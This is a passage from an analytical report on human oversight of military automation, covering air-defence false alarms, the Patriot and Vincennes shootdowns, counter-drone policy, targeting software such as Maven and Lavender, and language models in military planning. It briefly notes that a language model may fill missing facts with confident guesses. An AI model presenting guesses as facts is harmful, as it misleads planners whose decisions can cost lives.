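Operators who learn on quiet days that alarms are usually false may ignore a real one when a raid begins, while those trained only on simulated raids may believe every alarm on a quiet day. In nuclear warning, real attacks are even rarer and a mistaken response could do far more harm.

Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, because even if it caught all 100 hostile tracks, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to about 50 per cent. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to the tracks that the first one flagged, would leave about 98 real alarms and one false alarm, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. Two radars that compare the same descending jet with the same inaccurate profile will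 probably both be wrong.

### Twenty drones in 200 seconds

Even an operator who never mistakes a false alarm for a real one can run out of time. Suppose 20 drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second and the radar detects them all 10 kilometres away. They will arrive in 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to check each drone and approve a shot, she has time for only 10, and the other 10 get through.

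She would probably do worse in practice, because this calculation assumes that she starts at once, that every shot hits and that she can fire until the moment of impact. If she has to fire before a drone comes within two kilometres, she has 160 seconds and can deal with eight. Each false alarm takes another 20 seconds. A second operator would double the number, as long as they did not shoot at the same drones, but the attacker could respond by sending 40.

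One solution is to approve the destruction of drones in groups. If software sorts 20 drones into four groups of five, an operator can spend 40 seconds on each group and finish in 160 seconds. That gives her time to judge whether a group is attacking, but not to check that every drone belongs in it. She relies on the software for that part of the decision, so if it groups a friendly drone flying home with the attackers, she may approve its destruction without knowing it is there.

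A commander can set rules in advance for when the system fires automatically. The system might fire at anything that flies towards the base below 500 metres, inside a marked zone, between midnight and five, and gives no IFF reply. The human decision is then made earlier, when there is time to think. The commander can ask which flights are due that night and test the rules against last month's traffic. But the rules will also apply to cases that nobody thought of, such as a rescue helicopter with a broken transponder.

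The third option is to put the operator on the loop, with a veto over each shot. American policy treats some supervised defences of this kind more leniently than other autonomous weapons. A veto removes the delay, but the operator still needs 20 seconds to examine each track, so she can examine only 10 and the system fires at the other 10 unchecked. Running out of time therefore lets mistaken shots through, whereas it lets drones through when the operator has to approve each shot.

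Commanders can combine methods of control. They might allow automatic fire at small, low objects in a closed zone and require human approval for anything that could be a crewed aircraft. This works only if the software classifies objects correctly, because it uses the classification to choose which method applies.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system combines a radar, a control station and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

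The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. Both crew members died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's profile for such missiles was very broad because it drew on types from around the world, and the descending Tornado matched it. The British inquiry thought the profile should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

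The IFF check should have caught the mistake, but both the encrypted and unencrypted modes failed. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The Patriot battery could also have used an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

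The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice with false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for prevention, because transponders will sometimes fail and a defence needs to allow for that.

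In April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American Navy F/A-18. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three groups adds little assurance if they all rely on the same kind of radar and software. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

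The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained how unusual the conditions were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so if each had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce two or three mistakes.

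The mistakes were very rare as a share of all those flights, but common as a share of shots. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, and his team studied the inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train. He found that tests before the war had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it.

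Hawley described the culture of Patriot units as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He called the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should cast doubt on it. But he warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had done what the Army taught them.

Patriot's automation also had successes. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain interceptions of ballistic missiles and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It noted that a "largely automatic" system would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but recommended giving operators more oversight and control because Patriot had been designed for such attacks and had instead operated among many friendly aircraft.

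The Tornado's crew died after people had decided to fire, so an extra approval button would not have saved them. The Patriot crew would have had more control with a narrower missile profile, the missing IFF codes, a data link to headquarters and practice at recognising mistakes. The board was also puzzled that the military had not fixed the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

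### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system, which could track many aircraft at once, had collected accurate sensor data. The airliner was climbing, but the crew fired after hearing that it was a descending fighter.

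The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis picked up a civilian transponder signal. But an operator using a separate IFF control also received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use, and he reported an F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had pointed the equipment at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically.

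A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the airliner's flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Within minutes, the crew had several apparent reasons to think the aircraft was hostile, though none ruled out an airliner.

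Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, and General George Crist, the regional commander, put the time he had for the final decision at less than one minute. During the last half-minute or so, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display should have shown it climbing steadily. A more senior officer passed the report to Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time.

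Crist thought that stress and expectation best explained the false report. Medical experts had suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. *The Vicennes* [sic] *incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines another possibility, that someone confused the track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. An operator could then have read out a correct altitude for the wrong plane. Better displays might help with either problem, but stress would also call for different training, while a track mix-up would call for a different way of numbering tracks.

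Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision, because an attacker might also climb and Rogers had almost no time. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Both concluded that Rogers had acted properly given what he knew, though both were judging forces within their own chain of command.

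If Crowe was right, the airliner might have been shot down even with perfect altitude reports, because the crew would still have labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Local directives required ships to treat all tracks from Iran as presumed enemies, and Crist ordered a correction. Such a rule did not account for the base rate of civilian flights, since airliners also took off from Bandar Abbas.

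People trusted a wrong classification in the Tornado case, while those on the Vincennes relied on one another's reports instead of correct data. Giving people a larger role in air defence therefore does not always make it safer. Crowe recommended displays that separated vital information from the rest and clearly showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Counter-drone defence and recent friendly fire

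Small drones make identification harder because they can resemble birds on radar, and because a base may have its own drones in the air alongside those of the police, companies and hobbyists. The United States set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 for counter-drone defence in August 2025. The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense* pointed out that the memo creating it could not remove many of the obstacles to using counter-drone defences inside the country.

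Base commanders have since gained more authority. Guidance for American bases requires commanders to write local procedures within 60 days and allows trained contractors to operate counter-drone equipment. A contractor might therefore have to judge whether a drone above a fuel depot is a threat, a hobbyist's lost drone or a government aircraft.

On 26 February 2026, the American military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, lawmakers told Funk and Toropin (2026). According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, the border agency had not told the military that it was flying there. If so, the crew correctly identified the object as a drone and was mistaken only about whose it was. A shared list of flights would have helped the crew avoid that mistake, though a better camera might not have.

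Border officials had fired a laser near Fort Bliss about two weeks earlier. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that this shot hit no target, while DroneXL reports that the laser brought down four party balloons. The military must notify the aviation regulator whenever it takes counter-drone action in American airspace. This notice helps protect other aircraft, but the crew does not learn from it who owns the drone.

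Crews also still misidentify large aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F returning to its carrier in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. The carrier group had been under attack from Houthi missiles and drones. The Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Sailors can do this only if they have information the colleague has missed and enough time to share it.

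Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on 2 March 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles after misidentifying the jets. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian account of the same reporting, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar.

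The Kuwaiti case shows how misleading the base rate can be during a raid. The defenders had good reason to expect enemy aircraft, but an attack also brings friendly fighters into the air. Defenders then need to check alarms against friendly flight plans when they have the least time to do so. The case is not evidence that machines are worse than people at identifying aircraft, because neither account attributes it to automated classification.

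### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

American bases also face the opposite danger, that a drone will attack before they have anything to stop it. In *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (January 2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed.

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. He wrote that the Pentagon would not let its own rules delay its defences against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo is mainly about getting equipment approved and into use. It does not change the rules for operational use, so it gives operators no new permission to shoot.

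The memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. A corrected copy of 5 November instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

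Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, is not subject to extensive legal review. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should give conditional or temporary approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

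The argument for the memo is that delay is also a risk, which officials may overlook. An official who approves a jammer that disrupts an airport will probably be blamed, while one who doesn't act on the request may face no consequences even if a drone later hits the base. If a base has a 1 in 200 chance each month of an attack that a new system would stop, a six-month review carries a risk of about 3 per cent, compared with less than 0.2 per cent for a 10-day review. The longer review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay is likely to cause.

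Much of the paperwork may also add little safety. If the Army has tested a radar receiver, the Air Force may learn nothing by repeating the test. Beyond buying equipment, the memo requires that operators have the training, permissions and staff to use it lawfully and safely, which might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

Critics could object that the memo makes refusing a system harder than approving it, which may lead officials to approve systems they have doubts about. An official must justify a refusal in writing to a task force whose purpose is to field these systems, while the published accounts describe no similar duty to justify an approval. The corrected copy also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser before they reach the Pentagon's general counsel.

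Ten days may be enough to review a familiar jammer but too short for an interceptor that selects its own targets. The review period starts only when reviewers have the required information, which gives them some protection. But if they have to keep requesting test data to gain time, the deadline will cause a different kind of delay.

The rule against repeated safety reviews could be the riskiest part, depending on how officials interpret "the same use". Patriot's profile of anti-radiation missiles was meant to work anywhere, but it failed over Kuwait because there were so many friendly aircraft. A drone defence that is safe in an empty desert could be dangerous beside a busy airport, even with identical hardware and software. If reviewers treat a new location as a material change, they can check the local traffic and the base rate. Otherwise, they may approve the system based on evidence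 from a place with almost no friendly aircraft.

A faster review would not have prevented the Texas shootdown if, as DroneXL reports, the problem was that one agency had not told another about its drone. Before the memo appeared, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of the task force's policies, including its guidance on testing and use. The memo already requires officials to record delays and refusals. If they also recorded every friendly aircraft or drone that a crew targeted by mistake, the Pentagon could compare the harm from waiting with the harm from approving too soon.

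## Software that finds and ranks targets

Staff who plan an attack should have more time to check each target than an air-defence crew, which must deal with whatever is flying towards it. The planners choose their targets, and many are buildings that will still be there next week. Targeting software can remove that extra time by proposing targets faster than people can examine them.

### From sensor data to a ranked list

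The software first gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals, written reports and records of known sites. It converts these from different formats and places them on one map. Computer vision software, which is trained on labelled pictures, searches the images for objects such as missile launchers, then draws a box around each one and labels it. An analyst can confirm or reject the label.

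Before a labelled object becomes a target, the staff need to know whose it is, what it is for and whether destroying it would help the operation. For a launcher, the software might match the picture with a radio signal from the same place. For a building, this information often comes from a database entry written years ago, and image recognition may play no part.

Commanders can ask the American system, Maven, for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

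A ranking can hide how uncertain each target's label is, as an invented example shows. Suppose software multiplies each target's importance, out of ten, by the probability that its label is right. A launcher seen by drone an hour ago has an importance of 9 and a probability of 0.7, so it scores 6.3. A naval headquarters in the database has an importance of 7 and a probability of 0.95, so it scores 6.65 and ranks higher, even if nobody has looked at the building for seven years. If the software cut the probability to 0.6 for any site without a recent check, the headquarters would score 4.2 and fall below the launcher. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether the software makes that adjustment.

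Finally, the software proposes a way to attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, in which a user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

In American strikes, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists traditionally identify the target, targeting staff match it to the aims of the operation, lawyers advise, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) places Maven between the original intelligence and the later reviews. The later reviewers may therefore see a tidy summary instead of the evidence itself.

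Some checks are optional. One, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, is "target vetting", in which staff test whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Another is a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. That review had become routine in recent years, but no rule required it.

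### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The early software pointed analysts to the footage that deserved their attention. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people who stare at screens for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things (quoted in DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

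The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and does much more. It combines data on a map, tracks targets, recommends weapons and passes each target from one stage to the next. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Since late 2024 Palantir has also offered language models on classified networks, so that users can ask about the data in plain English. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

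On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget, and Feinberg wrote that the change would also bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University gave another reason for the change in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), saying that Maven lacked formal training because it was not yet a programme of record. If so, staff were using it in a major war before the armed services had organised formal training for it.

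Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to the latest public figures. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are Pentagon data from 2024, which Military Times took from a Bloomberg report. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer figure.

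The evidence for Maven's speed is stronger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At the same output, each target took about one hundredth of the human time.

Defenders of Maven reply that most of the working time it removed was drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If his figures are taken literally, 2,000 people did the analysis of 60 full-time analysts, so a cell of 20 people who did nothing but analysis would still give each target only a third as much thought. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and the exercises may not resemble a war. Even so, the exercises do not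 support CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", because matching a team's speed does not show that the judgments were as good.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said two days later that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. His words appear in the transcript published as the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average pace was:

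86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds per target

If ten teams had split the targets and reviewed them all within that day, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. An analyst could compare a database entry with a recent satellite picture in that time, but she would hardly have time to also find out where the entry came from, estimate who was inside the building and discuss the findings with a lawyer.

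A thousand strikes in a day are compatible with careful review, however, because targets can be checked beforehand. Caine said the attack resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that hundreds of the targets had been chosen in advance. If a thorough check takes a team two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, which ten teams in shifts could finish in a little over eight days.

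Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation of one of those strikes gave the Los Angeles Times a less reassuring account. They said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to settle the target list. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how the targets served the operation, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Both accounts could be true, since staff can rush to finish a plan that others began years earlier. An old plan can also be out of date, because a building's use may change after somebody has checked it.

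Reviewers had more time per target, on average, as the war went on. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes, so ten teams would have 42 minutes for each target. But forces must review any new targets they find while the war is under way, so the planners' head start matters less for these strikes than for those of the first day.

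Nobody outside the military knows how many of the targets the software proposed. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, with the language model Claude, suggested "hundreds of targets" and supplied coordinates. The Decoder puts the number at roughly 1,000 on the first day, which is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck. CSIS says only that the United States used Maven to help strike them, which could mean that the software found the targets or that it only displayed targets from an existing plan.

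Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI tools but did not name them. He said people would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A former senior defence official rejected the idea that AI was running the war. Neither said how long people spent on a decision or how often they refused a proposed target.

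### The strike on the school in Minab

A primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was among the first day's targets. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials and cannot be checked against the Pentagon's own report. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold that report until after the November elections at the earliest, The Straits Times revealed in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

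The best evidence concerns old data. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

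The mistake therefore began with people and their records, and could have led to the same strike without AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. In May, Klare wrote that AI's role was unclear.

By September the officials involved in the investigation were saying that the software had played a larger role. They said Maven received the site with its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

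Palantir's answer does not contradict the officials, because software can work as its maker intended while its users believe it does more. If users did believe that, each officer who saw the target on the screen had a reason to assume that somebody or something had already checked it. The allegation is that Maven quickly passed on a false label that appeared to have been checked. No public evidence shows that Maven misidentified the building, added it to the list without a person's involvement or ordered the attack.

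People also had several chances to stop the strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

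Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. This is a sensible use of software, because comparing every old entry with a recent image or a public map would tire a person. Before Minab, though, staff apparently relied on a check that did not exist. They now need to know how many bad targets the new function misses, or they may stop checking a target themselves when it flags nothing.

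### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's main battlefield software, Delta, also combines many sources, but it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for troops in the Donbas. According to CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, it has since gained live video with AI analysis, secure messages, tools to identify friendly forces and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. It takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones and allied intelligence, and civilians can report what they see through a chatbot.

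Delta and Maven both give decision-makers a shared picture, but those people work under different conditions. A strike by a Ukrainian drone with a video link can occupy three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. The pilot often watches the target until the end. A Tomahawk crew launches at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away and relies on what others have written about the target. Someone is more likely to question a mistaken label in the Ukrainian procedure, but only while the video link works and the pilot has time to look.

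The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final decision to a human operator. This is a commercial and practical choice that could change. CSIS argues that software is the only way to reduce the number of people behind each drone, and fewer people will have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about targeting software concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to an armed group. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

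According to the officers, early in the war the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew that about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The investigation does not establish how many of them Israel attacked.

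The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the program, since one that cross-references records and returns a score could fit either description. The factual dispute is over whether analysts examined each target independently. The military's rules require this, but the officers' testimony concerns what analysts did in practice, and no outside body has published the records that would settle the dispute.

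The officers in Israel alleged that the review itself took 20 seconds. This is much more serious than the 86-second average in Iran, which measures the rate of attack and does not show when the review took place.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that readers of Directive 3000.09 focus too much on drones and missiles, and that the important decision is increasingly made in the software that combines data, assigns targets and directs weapons. The paper proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without an operator, including software that commands a munition.

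They argue that the directive's test concerns what a system does, so a system need not be an aircraft or carry a warhead to meet it. They also point out that the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, requires controllability for AI systems as well as for the munitions they direct. If the rules cover only the missile, the program that chose its target could avoid the testing and review that the missile receives. They still want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, because they believe Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in battle.

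The Just Security article proposes keeping the present categories and tightening them. It asks the Pentagon to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be and to state where AI that proposes courses of action belongs. It accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any one weapon. The two proposals are thus closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly over whether the central definition has to change.

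Human control is hard to judge when software only recommends targets and an officer approves nearly all of them. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, ten of which are civilian sites. A careful officer rejects nine of the ten and approves the other 991 targets, an approval rate of 99.1 per cent. A careless officer approves all 1,000, which raises the approval rate by less than one percentage point but authorises nine more attacks on civilian sites.

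Under the present directive, both officers have selected the targets, so a missile that can strike only those targets is not autonomous. The CSIS definition gives the same result as long as the software cannot launch anything without the officer's click. The CSIS definition would matter more if a change of settings could remove the click, because it covers what an agent is capable of doing. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could lead to the military "doing targeting off of" Maven, instead of having people review the targets it proposes. That change might need no new hardware, and the CSIS definition would be more likely than the directive to cover it.

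Bondar and Mande also make a much broader claim, that the directive should apply to any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. This would certainly include software that recommends targets. It could also include the supply program that decides which battalion receives batteries, and perhaps weather forecasting software. Senior officials would then have to review thousands of programs as weapons, leaving less time for the few that choose whom to attack.

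Even with a tighter definition that specified exactly how many tanks make up a target group, the Pentagon would not know whether the officer looked at the tanks before she clicked.

A more useful rule might apply to any program that proposes targets, whether or not the Pentagon calls it a weapon. It could require the screen to show the date of the newest evidence for each target, and require a new review of any site whose record is more than a few months old. Supervisors would learn little from an officer's approval rate alone, since even a careful officer would approve most of a good list. But they could add ten known civilian sites to a practice list of 1,000 and count how many the officer rejects, which would be about nine for a careful officer and none for a careless one.

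## Planning and wargaming with language models

Unlike a target list, a military plan also sets out which units move, when, by which roads and with how much fuel, so one mistake in it can affect a whole force. Armed forces have begun to use language models to help write plans. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It can summarise an order, answer questions about it or draft a new one.

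### From mission to orders

Military staffs plan in a set sequence of steps, and software can now do part of the work in each. Suppose a brigade must cross a river and take a town within four days. Its staff first reads the order from higher headquarters to find the tasks, deadlines and limits. A language model can list these from hundreds of pages within minutes. If it leaves out a limit, such as a ban on shelling near a dam, the officer who checks the list has to notice the omission.

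The staff then writes down its assumptions, which are things it cannot confirm but must treat as true to continue planning. It might assume that the enemy will not blow up the bridges. A language model that lacks a fact may fill the gap with a guess, worded as confidently as the facts around it, so the officers may not realise that the plan contains an assumption.

The next step is to develop courses of action, or candidate plans. The brigade might cross one bridge with all its strength, cross three at once, or wait for engineers to build another. Each plan should be possible in the time available, worth the losses it risks, able to achieve the mission and clearly different from the others. A model can write ten plans in a few minutes, but the commander has little choice if all ten are versions of the same frontal attack.

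The staff tests each plan in a wargame. One officer plays the brigade, another plays the enemy, and they respond to each other's moves until the plan succeeds or fails. Software can play the enemy or simulate the battle many times. The U.S. Air Force tried an AI-enabled tool called WarMatrix in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, including planners from allied countries, according to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*.

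After the wargame, the staff compares the plans on measures such as speed, losses and risk. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into orders for each unit. Software can score the plans and draft the orders. The staff can also use general-purpose chatbots for routine drafting, although some suppliers have tried to limit military uses by contract. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

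### Thunderforge and the Agent Network

A Pentagon project called Thunderforge aims to combine many of these steps in one system. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave the American company Scale AI a contract to build a prototype. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI supplies AI agents, Microsoft supplies language models and Anduril supplies Lattice, its software for combining sensor data. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. The system's users are the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) reported that it should help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a whole region and assess strategy.

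Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that the Pacific command planned to try the project's tools in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. By October 2026 both commands were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item in the trade publication Breaking Defense. Planning teams with the software reportedly finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups and produced work that was at least as good. Agents reportedly built simulations in hours, a job that used to take specialists weeks of coding.

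These figures come from promotional material. The Breaking Defense item describes an e-book by Scale AI and identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". Scale AI advertises a 36 per cent cut in total planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, although the test covered only mission analysis. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by 9 per cent.

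Scale AI has larger ambitions for the system. Writing for the company in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are published. They want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, and they want the commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". When they wrote in January 2026, the company was still planning to design these agents, so the article offers no evidence that the method works.

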